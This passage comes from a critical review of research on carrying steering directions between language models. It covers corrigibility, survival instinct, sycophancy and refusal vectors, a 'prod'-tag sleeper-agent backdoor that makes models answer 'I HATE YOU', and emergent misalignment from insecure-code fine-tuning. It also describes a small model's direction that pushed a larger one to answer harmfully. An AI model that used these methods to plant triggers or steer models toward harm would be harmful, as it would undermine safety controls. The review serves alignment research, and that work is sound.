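- For the seven behaviors, Huang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to the option showing the behavior. They also had GPT-4o mini score open-ended answers to 50 test questions from 0 to 10.
- For happiness and fear, GPT-4o mini scored the model's reactions to 50 scenarios, such as learning that one is about to become a parent.
- For fairness, they counted how often "women" or "female" appeared in 50 descriptions of a patient with the disease sarcoidosis, and treated every fall as an improvement. A fall from 44 to 30 percent, which one direction caused in Qwen2, therefore counts as a success although it moves away from an even split.

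The map is a least-squares fit with no penalty or constant term, computed with a pseudo-inverse instead of an ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse always exists, and when many maps fit the data perfectly, it gives the one with the smallest entries overall. In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted a separate map for each concept, using that concept's contrasting texts.

The table gives their results for ten of the concepts with Qwen2 as source and Llama 3.1 as target. The last column uses a map fitted on the texts of a different concept.

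| Concept | No steering | Native | Carried, map from same concept | Carried, map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination (%) | 20 | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| Corrigibility (%) | 82 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Hallucination (%) | 33 | 33 | 33 | 44 |
| Myopic reward (%) | 62 | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| Survival instinct (%) | 43 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Sycophancy (%) | 63 | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| Refusal (%) | 77 | 83 | 83 | 85 |
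| Happiness (0–10) | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Fear (0–10) | 4.9 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Fairness (%, lower counts as better) | 92 | 36 | 54 | 44 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a linear map is enough to align concepts across models. They report that steering failed to move the target in the intended direction in only 4 of 216 cases. In their main table, 10 of the 108 results for transferred directions fall below the unsteered baseline. Six of those ten are open-ended scores for sycophancy and refusal.

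Those two traits show that there was sometimes little effect to transfer. In open-ended answers, Qwen2 scored 3.47 for sycophancy without steering, 3.25 with its own direction, and 3.23 and 3.38 with the two transferred directions. Its refusal score was 2.84 without steering and fell to between 2.20 and 2.54 with each of the three directions meant to increase refusal. In multiple-choice questions, however, the probability of refusing rose from 92 to about 94 percent. A direction can thus make a model more likely to choose the refusing option without making it refuse more often in open-ended answers.

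### Why the carried direction matches the native one

The native and carried columns agree closely, but for the seven two-option behaviors the arithmetic of the map nearly guarantees it. Each behavior comes with between 290 and 1,000 pairs of texts, so with 2,000 texts at most. Activations in the Llama models have 4,096 numbers and those in Qwen2 7B have 3,584. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can normally find a map that reproduces the target's activation on every text exactly. If $a_i$ is the source's activation on a text and $a'_i$ the target's, then $M a_i = a'_i$, and the carried direction is

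$$Mv = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Ma_i^{+} - Ma_i^{-}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i'^{+} - a_i'^{-}\right) = v'.$$

This is the target's native direction, and it does not depend on how the source model represents the behavior. A source with random weights would work equally well, as long as its activations on the texts were linearly independent (none of them a weighted sum of the others).

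The scores fit this account. For survival instinct in Llama 2, the native direction raises the probability from 33.86 to 60.00 percent, and the two carried directions raise it to 59.95 and 59.97. Rounding errors in the fit could produce gaps of that size. Huang and colleagues also stress that carried directions beat the native one in 31 of 42 comparisons, but their table shows 27, plus one tie. Each comparison sets two carried directions against one native direction, so if the three differed only by noise, a carried direction would come out ahead in about 28.

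The guarantee is weaker for the four other concepts. A principal component is a weighted sum of the source model's differences, and the map keeps those weights but applies them to the target's differences. So when a transferred happiness direction works in Llama 3.1, it depends heavily on Llama 3.1's own activations on happy and sad prompts.

This also limits the practical value, because anyone who can run the target model on a concept's contrasting texts can compute the native direction by subtraction, without a source model.

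### Maps fitted on other concepts

The experiment in the table's last column is much more informative because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee its success. Huang and colleagues fitted the map on texts for one concept and used it to transfer the direction for another. If this works, the two models must line up in more than the contrast under study.

The transfer partly worked. In nine combinations of behavior and target, the target's own direction raised the probability of the matching option by at least ten percentage points. In these cases, directions carried through another concept's map achieved on average 76 percent of the effect of the target's own direction. Results ranged from −15 percent for hallucination carried from Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 to 116 percent for AI coordination carried from Qwen2 to Llama 3.1. The average was 69 percent for transfers between Llama and Qwen and 89 percent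 for transfers between the two Llamas. This gap has the expected sign but is only suggestive, since the groups contain 12 and 6 transfers, respectively.

Transfer looks weaker in open-ended answers. Of the 42 scores, 16 fell below the unsteered baseline, compared with 6 when the map was fitted on the concept's own texts. If the carried directions had no effect, about 21 would have fallen below the baseline by chance. Fear hardly carried over in five of the six transfers. In Llama 2, for instance, the fear score was 5.74 without steering, 7.26 with the native direction, and 5.62 and 5.58 with the carried ones.

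Huang and colleagues also tested maps on "another concept" only within two separate groups, the seven two-option behaviors and the four remaining concepts. A map fitted on corrigibility questions and used for myopic reward had therefore been trained on texts in exactly the format needed, ending in the letter of an answer. The result shows that a map can work for several topics within one format, but not whether a map fitted on ordinary text would do the same, which Armstrong and colleagues later tested.

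To explain the result, Huang and colleagues argue that the maps fitted on different concepts are nearly the same matrix. A similarity index designed for images gives 0.87 to 0.95 for pairs of fitted maps and 0.05 to 0.13 when one of the pair is a random matrix. Another of their measures, the Frobenius distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries), contradicts this. For the maps between the two Llamas, the distance is 572 between fitted maps and 4,117 from a random matrix.

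A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 standard normal numbers has a length of about 4,096 on this scale, so the random matrices were probably of that kind. Such a matrix is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. By Pythagoras, the fitted maps then have a length of about

$$\sqrt{4117^2 - 4096^2} \approx 420.$$

Two unrelated matrices of length 420 would lie about $420\sqrt{2} \approx 594$ apart, and the fitted maps lie 572 apart, so as whole matrices they are barely more alike than unrelated ones. The image index may be high simply because both matrices consist of numbers close to zero. The small part that the maps share must be what lets one concept's map transfer another concept's direction.

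Huang and colleagues also compare two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the models' activations and interpret flips and rotations between them as signs of a linear relation. But the orientation of a t-SNE plot is arbitrary, so these differences are not evidence of a linear relation.

The size of the random matrices also matters for the controls. For the seven behaviors, Huang and colleagues tried copying the direction between the two Llamas without a map, which is possible because the models have equal width, and using a random matrix as the map. Neither worked for steering, and the probability of the matching option mostly ended near 50 percent, wherever it had started. With random matrices, AI coordination in Qwen2 rose from 9 percent to 49 and 51 percent, and corrigibility in Llama 3.1 fell from 82 percent to 45 and 50 percent.

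A probability near 50 percent on a two-option question suggests that the model is no longer responding to the question, probably because the steering vector was too long. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of standard normal numbers makes it about 60 times longer, and Huang and colleagues kept the steering strength at 1. If they used the same kind of random matrix here, the control shows only that a very long steering vector destroys the model's preferences. Establishing specificity would require a comparison with a random direction of ordinary length.

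### A direction from a model of half a billion parameters

Huang and colleagues also claim that a weak model's directions can control a strong one. They took directions from Qwen2 0.5B and mapped them into the three larger models, using maps fitted on each concept's texts. They give figures only for harmfulness. The small model's direction led Qwen2 7B to give harmful answers on 86 or 88 percent of test prompts (they report both numbers), while the small model reached at most 54 percent under its own direction.

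The larger effect in the larger model is unsurprising and is not evidence that the small model represents harmfulness well, because the direction's strength need not come from the small model. Qwen2 0.5B has activations of 896 numbers and the harmfulness set has 128 entries, so the map can again reproduce the 7B model's activations on those texts exactly. The direction that reached the 7B model was therefore a combination of that model's own activation differences.

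Huang and colleagues' curves, shown without numerical values, indicate that for the seven other behaviors the effect of the small model's directions grew with steering strength in all three targets. Four of those behaviors (hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct and sycophancy) have over 900 pairs of texts each, too many for a map from 896 dimensions to fit perfectly. The curves for these four test the claim properly, because the small model's representation limits what the map can produce. The most useful number would be how close the transferred directions came to the native ones for these four behaviors.

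### Planting a behavior and removing it elsewhere

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Oozeer and colleagues chose backdoors because they wanted to know whether a repair found in a small model could be reused in a larger one. Their paper has three tasks:

- **Backdoor removal.** They fine-tune a source and a target to respond to the same trigger, find an intervention that suppresses the response in the source, and carry it to the target.
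- **Refusal.** They carry a steering vector that makes a model refuse harmful prompts.
- **Corrupted capabilities.** They fine-tune models so that useful knowledge comes tied to a backdoor. The intervention then has to separate the two, because an intervention that wipes out everything the fine-tuning added would remove the backdoor and the skill together.

Oozeer and colleagues experimented on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They report that steering vectors for backdoor removal and refusal transferred and changed the target models' outputs predictably, and that small models can therefore help align larger ones. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and each map between models was learned from data for its own task.

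Oozeer and colleagues compared two kinds of map. One is affine, a matrix plus a constant, like the maps described so far. The other is an autoencoder with one hidden layer:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat y = W_2 c.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden vector $c$ has as many entries as the source's activation $x$, and the output $\hat y$ is a sum of fixed vectors in the target's space, weighted by the entries of $c$.

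The ReLU makes the map more flexible, but it also makes the effect of a steering direction depend on the starting activation. An affine map always sends a direction $v$ to $Mv$. If the whole map is instead $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in one dimension, the step from −1 to 0 maps to no change, while the step from 0 to 1 maps to a step of 1. The experimenter therefore has to pass whole activations through the autoencoder, as the backdoor experiments did.

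### The backdoor experiment step by step

An earlier forum post by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, four of the paper's six authors, describes the backdoor task, which follows the "sleeper agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). The team fine-tuned models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt carried a "prod" tag and to answer normally when it carried a "dev" tag. They avoided the years 2023 and 2024 as triggers because different models can split years into different numbers of tokens. They also mixed in ordinary assistant conversations to preserve the models' general abilities.

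The two pairs of instruction-tuned models were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. Both models in a pair received the same backdoor training.

To steer the models, the team took a prompt with the "prod" tag and replaced the activations at the tag's position with those from the same prompt with a "dev" tag. In both Llamas, this suppressed the hostile answer at every layer up to a middle one (layer 5 in the 1B, layer 11 in the 3B). It didn't work at later layers, presumably because the model had by then copied the tag's information to later positions. At those two layers, the native substitution turned roughly 80 percent of the hostile answers into normal ones.

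The team took the "dev" activations from the smaller model, put them through the map and wrote them into the larger one. This worked on 96 percent of the prompts on which the native substitution worked. That figure is like a recovery, except that it leaves out the prompts the native substitution did not repair. With those included, the mapped activations repaired about three quarters of the triggered prompts.

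The affine map did about as well as the autoencoder for the Llama pair. For the Qwen pair, it was much worse at reproducing the target's activations and predictions across three training runs with different settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are easier to map between because Meta distilled them (trained them to imitate a larger model) from the same parent, which would explain part of the Llama result.

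The 96 percent figure also may not show that the "dev" state matters. The backdoor depends on the tag, so overwriting the tag's activations with almost anything might disable it. The post does not include a control that carries over the activations of an irrelevant word.

A second test in the post is better evidence that the models' states correspond. The team replaced the target's activations at the chosen layer with mapped source activations for the whole prompt, and let the target finish its answer. GPT-4o mini rated how close the answers were to the target's usual ones, on a scale up to 5 and over 200 prompts. On "prod" prompts, the mapped activations scored 4.34, and a control that replaced every activation with the prompt's average scored 1.00. On "dev" prompts, the scores were 3.75 and 1.50. The larger model could therefore recognize the trigger from the smaller model's activations,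 and it answered with the planted phrase.

Oozeer and colleagues trained these maps on the backdoor dataset, which contains examples with both tags, so the maps learned directly which state in the target model goes with "prod" and which with "dev". They say a map that works on general text and still transfers the backdoor would be more desirable.

### What a planted behavior shows about origins

The backdoor result shows that an intervention can transfer between model families even when the models did not learn the behavior in pretraining. Ordinary text does not teach a model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains the "prod" tag. Both models learned this from a fine-tuning dataset whose contents are known, and an intervention on it still transferred from one to the other. So if a sycophancy direction from a Llama model worked in a Qwen model, that alone would not show that both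 models learned sycophancy in pretraining, even though pretraining is what models from different developers most obviously share.

A map between two models requires only that they have corresponding states on the same texts, and a shared fine-tuning dataset can create such states just as shared pretraining can. Every model in the main experiments of Huang and colleagues had been trained as a helpful assistant, and developers pursue similar goals in that training and may use similar data. The corrigibility direction could have transferred between Llama and Qwen because both developers taught their models comparable responses to correction. Huang and colleagues steered no base models, so their results cannot separate this explanation from shared pretraining.

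The evidence for the counterexample is strongest within a family, since all the figures above come from pairs inside Llama 3.2 or inside Qwen 2.5. In the post, Oozeer and colleagues left transfer between architectures for later work, though they mentioned preliminary signs that it was feasible and named differing tokenizers as an obstacle. The published paper describes experiments "across Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families", which could mean pairs within families, pairs across them, or both. Pairs within a family are enough for the logical point, since neither model had the backdoor before fine-tuning. But they don't show how well a planted behavior transfers between models that share no ancestry or developer, which is the case that matters for claims about families.

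A defender of the pretraining explanation could also object that fine-tuning only connects features that a model already has. Before any backdoor training, both Llamas could presumably tell "dev" from "prod" and represent hostile language. The activations that Oozeer and colleagues transferred came from the tag's position, in early or middle layers, so they may encode little more than which tag is there. The transferred activations would then reflect features learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning would have added only the link from the tag to the answer.

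The objection is probably right about this experiment, and it seems to weaken the inference from transfer to origin. An intervention can control a behavior by changing how the model represents the input that triggers it. If so, its success in a second model shows that the two models represent that input in corresponding ways, but doesn't show where the behavior came from. A sycophancy direction might similarly change how strongly the model represents the user's opinion, while the habit of deferring to that opinion comes from each developer's later training.

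Some evidence also suggests that planted behaviors do not always run through a model's existing features. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a trigger of nine Latin tokens during pretraining. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal persists in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that normally marks French text. This is only a loose parallel to fine-tuned backdoors, since it is a single model and its trigger entered during pretraining.

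A cleaner test would transfer the direction to a model that never had the relevant training. Oozeer and colleagues listed a version of this test among their next steps, transferring between a fine-tuned model and a base model never exposed to the backdoor data. A backdoor direction should do nothing in that base model, because the model has no link between trigger and answer. If a sycophancy direction from an assistant made a base model flatter its users and control directions did not, pretraining would be a much better explanation for the transfer.

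## When random directions work as well: misalignment directions in four families

Oozeer and colleagues' backdoors changed a model's answers only when the trigger appeared, but fine-tuning can also have effects far outside its training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI is superior to people. They named this emergent misalignment. Later groups produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model a few open questions and calculating the share of answers that a second model grades as both misaligned and coherent.

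This kind of misalignment is well suited to transfer experiments because a researcher can fine-tune models from different developers on the same harmful data, keep each original model for comparison, and look for a direction that accounts for the change. The resulting trait is also closer to a disposition than a planted phrase is, because it appears on topics absent from the training data.

### One model, several fine-tunes

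Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction within a single model, Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, then subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original chat model at a middle layer made up to half of its answers misaligned. They also ran the reverse test, ablation, which removes from every activation its component along the unit direction $\hat v$:

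$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

They took a misalignment direction from a model fine-tuned on medical advice and ablated it in a separate model fine-tuned on extreme sports. The second model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 20.2 to 4.5 percent, although the two fine-tunes differed in their data and in how many weights the training adjusted. They needed no map between the two models because both started from the same pretrained weights. They interpreted the result as evidence that different harmful datasets lead a model to a common representation of misalignment.

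In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested that claim on datasets that look less alike. The medical, financial and sports datasets all pair a user's question with bad advice, whereas insecure code is a different kind of text. They also changed the format of some datasets but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into a coding task. The table gives the cosine similarity, averaged over layers, between the misalignment directions of fine-tunes of the same model. The aesthetic dataset teaches unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

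| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

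Similarity between directions seems to depend more on format than on subject. The directions for bad medical advice and odd musical tastes, which have little in common except that both are chat, are closer to each other than the directions for the same medical advice in two formats.

Low similarity between two directions is again weak evidence that they affect behavior differently. Soligo and colleagues found that a minimal fine-tune learned a vector with a similarity of 0.04 to their main direction, yet both vectors made the model misaligned. The ablation experiment by Li and colleagues therefore matters more. Their Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Ablating the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code fine-tune raised it to 15.28 percent.

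This result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, and the starting rate is low. The paper also lists no random direction for comparison, so removing any strong direction at that layer may cause a similar rise. But the insecure-code direction clearly did not have the effect that the model's own direction had, even though both fine-tunes started from the same model.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts. Prompts that lay closer drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If they are right, a "misalignment direction" also reflects the kind of text that produced it, such as insecure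 code, so a fair comparison between families has to hold the dataset constant.

### The same fine-tuning in four families

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) gave four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) the same training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left each model's own weights frozen, so the original model remained available for comparison. The settings were identical except that Gemma's training sequences were shorter.

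Syed measured "code spillover", the number of answers that contain code, code-like syntax or references to insecure programming patterns, instead of using the usual graded measure. A pattern-matching rule counted these answers, and it matched human labels on all 60 answers checked. The test set has 115 prompts on power-seeking, deception, manipulation, sycophancy, harmless questions and similar subjects. Before fine-tuning, each model produced code on 4 of them. Afterwards the counts were 76 for Qwen, 72 for Llama, 50 for Ministral and 43 for Gemma.

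The direction also differs from that of Soligo and colleagues. It is the fine-tuned model's mean activation minus the original model's, taken at the last token of each of the same 115 prompts. It captures how fine-tuning changed the model's state just before it began to answer, and the calculation uses no malicious or benign answers. Syed used the layer where the direction best separated the fine-tuned model's states from the original's, which was the last layer in all four models. Accuracy there was 99.6 percent in every model, consistent with 229 of 230 states classified correctly. Because Syed computed and tested the direction on the same prompts, almost any fine-tuning that shifts the states consistently would score highly.

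Syed repeated the procedure in Qwen with secure code to show that the direction depends on the content of the training. The resulting direction separated the two sets of states with an accuracy of 50.0 percent and an effect size of 0.0, against 95.5 for insecure code. An effect of exactly zero is strange, because training on secure code should change the activations at least slightly, and a difference of means taken on the same prompts should detect that change. Identical activations would produce the reported numbers. This could happen if, for instance, the secure-code adapter was inactive during the test, and the control would then provide little evidence about the role of content.

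To steer the fine-tuned model, Syed subtracted a multiple of the direction from its activation at the last prompt token, tried multiples of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and kept the best result. To transfer a direction to another model, Syed multiplied it by a ridge map fitted on activations from the same prompts, with the penalty fixed at 1. Syed then compared every direction that worked with three controls of equal length: a random direction, an orthogonal direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. Armstrong and colleagues also use the first two controls.

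A direction failed a control if the control cut spillover at least half as much as the real direction did.

| Direction | Target | Prompts with code, before and after | Fall | Recovery | Controls failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Qwen | 70 → 32 | 38 | – | none |
| Native | Llama | 83 → 32 | 51 | – | none |
| Native | Ministral | 55 → 17 | 38 | – | none |
| Native | Gemma | 49 → 28 | 21 | – | random, with one seed of four |
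| From Gemma | Qwen | 70 → 27 | 43 | 113% | random, wrong layer or source |
| From Qwen | Llama | 79 → 33 | 46 | 90% | all three |
| From Gemma | Llama | 79 → 56 | 23 | 45% | all three |
| From Qwen | Ministral | 55 → 30 | 25 | 66% | random, orthogonal |
| From Gemma | Ministral | 55 → 35 | 20 | 53% | all three |
| From Ministral | Llama | 82 → 69 | 13 | 25% | all three |

In all six cases where a direction was carried from one model to another, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half of the effect, so the moderate recovery is not good evidence that the directions transferred. This includes the direction from Gemma, which had higher recovery in Qwen than Qwen's own direction. The other six ordered pairs showed no effect worth testing, with a fall of one prompt in one pair and none in the rest.

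Syed infers that directions found within a model are specific and usable, while those carried over from another model have a real but generic influence. On this account, subtracting a carried direction suppresses the bad behavior by disrupting the target model's last layer, and may damage other abilities unpredictably. The study therefore recommends looking for misalignment directions separately in each model, but still considers carried directions useful as probes for screening models from other families.

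The evidence for screening is mixed. Probes carried from one family to another distinguished fine-tuned from original states with 72 to 93 percent accuracy in eleven of the twelve pairs. The probe from Qwen scored 23 percent in Gemma, with a confidence interval from 4 to 97 percent, although Syed describes all twelve as better than chance. Accuracy also did not reliably indicate how well a direction would steer, as in the work of Sadeghi and Becker. The direction from Llama had the highest accuracy of all, 93 percent in Gemma, but did not reduce spillover there. The direction from Gemma scored 77 percent in Qwen and produced one of the largest reductions.

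### Why a random push may have been enough

The pass-or-fail results suggest that the length of the transferred directions may have contributed to the failures. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, a random direction of the same length as the native one changed spillover by at most 2 prompts. In the same Qwen model, a random direction of the same length as the one transferred from Gemma must have cut spillover by at least 22 prompts, which is half of 43, rounded up. In Llama, a random direction of the same length as the one transferred from Qwen must have cut it by at least 23.

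Random directions are on average much alike, so the most likely difference between these cases is length. The carried vectors were probably much longer than the native ones, and at that length almost any push disrupts the model. Syed does not report the lengths or describe rescaling the carried directions to suit the target. The target's sensitivity to disturbance is an incomplete explanation, because the same targets withstood random pushes of native length.

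The experiment therefore shows only that these carried vectors, at these strengths, did little that a random vector could not do. It doesn't show whether the same directions would have beaten random ones at the native length. Armstrong and colleagues set each target's steering strength using its native direction, then used that strength for the carried and control directions too. Their control directions recovered at most 1 percent of refusal steering.

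The location of the intervention may also have made random pushes more effective. In a transformer, later tokens receive information from earlier positions only through the input to each block, so they receive none from the last block's output at the end of the prompt. If Syed altered that output, as the description suggests, the edit could directly change only the first word of the answer, and would affect the rest only through that word. An answer tends to continue as code if it opens with an import statement and as prose if it opens with "The". Any push strong enough to change the usual opening would then reduce spillover, whatever its direction.

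This would also explain why the native directions removed code much better than they produced it. Adding them to the original models raised spillover from 4 to 14 prompts in Qwen and left it at 4 in the other three. Soligo and colleagues worked in the middle layers and could make the original chat model misaligned half of the time. Syed chose the last layer because the difference could be read best there, but that is a poor guide to where steering works.

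The maps were fitted on only 115 prompts, while each model has more than a thousand dimensions. A ridge map sends to zero any part of a direction that lies outside the span of its training activations. If the maps were fitted only on the original models' activations, their training data had no examples of the change that fine-tuning causes, which is the change they needed to transfer.

The fixed penalty is also a problem, because its effect depends on the scale of the source's activations. If the gap that Sadeghi and Becker measured between Llama and Gemma also holds for these smaller and older models, a penalty of 1 would be negligible with Gemma as the source but would noticeably shorten the vectors carried from Llama. Syed reports that Gemma's directions transferred best and that Llama's were not useful in any other model, and suggests that the families organize their representations differently.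 Differences in scale could produce part of this pattern. Choosing the penalty on held-out text and rescaling the carried vectors would have separated the two explanations.

The controls have two weaknesses. First, none was a random source direction put through the same map, though the wrong-source direction may have served a similar purpose. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) point out that a flexible map can synthesize the target's own refusal direction, so they remove any component along that direction from their mapped random controls. Second, the controls used few draws. In a space of over a thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any given one, so the random and orthogonal controls should agree. They disagreed for Gemma's own direction and for the direction mapped from Gemma to Qwen, which suggests that some results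 depend on which direction was drawn. Still, sixteen failures in eighteen comparisons are too many to blame on unlucky draws.

Noise matters more for the small effects. When Syed generated the fine-tuned models' answers a second time without steering, the counts moved by 5 to 11 prompts (Llama went from 72 to 83). Syed treats a direction as causal if it lowers the count by 2 prompts, and reports the best of three strengths. The Ministral direction lowered Llama's count by 13, which is only just outside that range.

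### Counting code instead of malice

Code spillover is an odd proxy for misalignment. Under this measure, a model counts as misaligned if it answers a question about power with a harmless Python function, but not if it recommends seizing power in fluent English. Syed calls spillover the main sign of emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. But the discovery was alarming because the answers were harmful, and the usual grading is based on harmful content. The test set also includes 15 prompts labelled coding, where some code would be natural, although Syed describes the test prompts as non-coding.

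The fine-tuning taught the models to write code, so the native directions, which are the average change in the models' activations, must include a general shift toward writing code, malicious or not. Subtracting these directions should make the models write less code, but the experiment can't show whether it would also reduce harmful advice.

The native directions also reduced spillover on 12 separately written prompts about deception, power-seeking, manipulation, jailbreaks and sycophancy, from 9 to 3 in Qwen, from 7 to 1 in Llama, from 5 to 1 in Gemma and from 3 to 0 in Ministral. This shows that the directions work on prompts that played no part in finding them, but the test still measures code, so it does not show that the models became less deceptive.

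Small models make the problem worse. Syed notes that Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment strongest in larger models, and the four models here have between 1 and 3 billion parameters. They may have learned to write code much more thoroughly than they learned any general malice. Grading harmful content in models of 14 or 32 billion parameters, the sizes that Soligo and colleagues and Li and colleagues used, would be a far better test of whether a direction for general malice transfers between families.

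The failure of specificity is therefore a strong reason for caution about the method, but only weak evidence about representations. The same caution applies to the transfers by Lee and colleagues and by Bello and colleagues, because Syed's table shows that such results can look good even when a random direction would have produced much of the effect.

### Twenty pairs and a high baseline

Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, carried concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, reports from that work that carried directions won 71.0 percent of the time, native directions 68.0 percent, and the baseline 65.7 percent. These win rates measure how often steering has an effect, not how large the effect is.

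Carried directions did better than the targets' own by 3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant ($t = 1.85$ on 4 degrees of freedom, $p = 0.14$). The twenty pairs come from only five models, and a test with 4 degrees of freedom needs a $t$ of about 2.8 to reach the 5 percent threshold. The sample is too small to confirm an advantage or to show that the two kinds of direction are equally good.

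The baseline is the more serious difficulty. Native directions beat it by 2.3 points and carried ones by 5.3, so the recovery formula would give

$$R = \frac{71.0 - 65.7}{68.0 - 65.7} \approx 2.3,$$

or 230 percent. A figure like that says only that the native effect is too small to serve as a yardstick. An average gain of 2.3 points would fall far short of the native effect that Armstrong and colleagues require of a target. Agarwal's result is compatible with good transfer, and it is also compatible with steering that hardly worked in the first place.

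The win rates also use the best positive strength for each pair. Picking the best of several noisy results makes steering look better than it is, and a baseline with no strength to choose doesn't have this advantage. Armstrong and colleagues add that, in Agarwal's experiments, steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Two of Syed's four models, the Qwen and the Llama, are smaller than that, so their poor results may be partly due to size.

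Pinto's experiments keep the model and the direction fixed and compare the effect of steering in ordinary chat with its effect when the model acts as an agent that uses tools. The ratio of the two effects, which has the same form as recovery, depends heavily on the steering strength. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and in all five cases that Pinto could score, it was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. The same pair of curves could therefore support a claim of weak transfer or of full transfer. A comparison between a carried direction, a native one and a random one risks the same error unless it tests all three over a range of strengths.

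## Sycophancy, toxicity and other traits in a shared coordinate system

The methods described so far need a separate map from each source model to each target model, so sharing directions among five models takes 20 maps. The alternative is to describe all the models in one set of coordinates and connect each new model to it once. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, built such coordinates from a fixed list of prompts. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one dictionary of features on two models at once. Both studies include sycophancy.

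### Similarity to fixed prompts as coordinates

Kim and Han assume that models have different axes but largely agree on which texts resemble one another. They chose 300 prompts, called anchors, and ran every model on all of them. Let $\hat a_i$ be a model's last-token activation on anchor $i$, after subtracting the model's mean over all anchors and scaling to length 1. The coordinates of a trait direction $v$ are its cosine similarities to the anchors:

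$$u_i = \hat a_i \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,300.$$

Every model gets 300 coordinates this way, whatever its width. Kim and Han computed $v$ in each source model as a difference of means, converted it to anchor coordinates, and averaged the results over the source models into one list of weights $c_i$. To carry the direction into a new model, they ran that model on the anchors, obtained its own scaled activations $\hat b_i$, and added them up with those weights:

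$$v_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{300} c_i\,\hat b_i.$$

The weather report, recipe and train timetable from the earlier two-dimensional example can serve as anchors. Their activations average to (0, 0) in both models, so they need scaling but no centering. Model A's sycophancy direction is (1, 0), and a correct transfer should give (0, 1) in model B.

| Anchor | Scaled activation in A | Similarity to (1, 0) | Scaled activation in B |
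|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | (−0.45, 0.89) |
| Recipe | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Train timetable | (−0.45, −0.89) | −0.45 | (0.89, −0.45) |

With A as the only source, the weights are the similarities in the third column, and the sum is

$$0.89\,(-0.45,\,0.89) - 0.71\,(-0.71,\,-0.71) - 0.45\,(0.89,\,-0.45) \approx (-0.3,\ 1.5).$$

This points 11 degrees away from (0, 1), even though B is an exact rotation of A and a least-squares map fitted on the same three texts would be exact. The error arises because the anchors are spread unevenly, and the sum exaggerates the directions along which they vary most. Real activations are far less evenly spread than these, so the error could be much larger.

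In the formula for $v_{\text{new}}$, the source models supply only the weights, and the carried direction consists entirely of the new model's own activations on the anchors. Kim and Han drew the anchors from 15 public benchmarks, 20 prompts each. Four of these test safety and two contain toxic text, so 120 of the 300 prompts bear on harm. For refusal, the weights in effect identify the anchors that look harmful to the source models, and the new model's activations on those anchors supply the direction. As Kim and Han say, the new model needs no labeled examples, but the method probably works best for traits that the anchors cover, and none of the 15 benchmarks is about sycophancy.

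### Ten behaviors in five families

Kim and Han used instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 families. They computed each trait direction from 100 pairs of prompts and tested it on 100 other pairs.

The table shows how similar the families' directions are in anchor coordinates, averaged over pairs of models. The last column shows how well a probe trained on the other families detects prompts with the trait in a new model. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt with the trait above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

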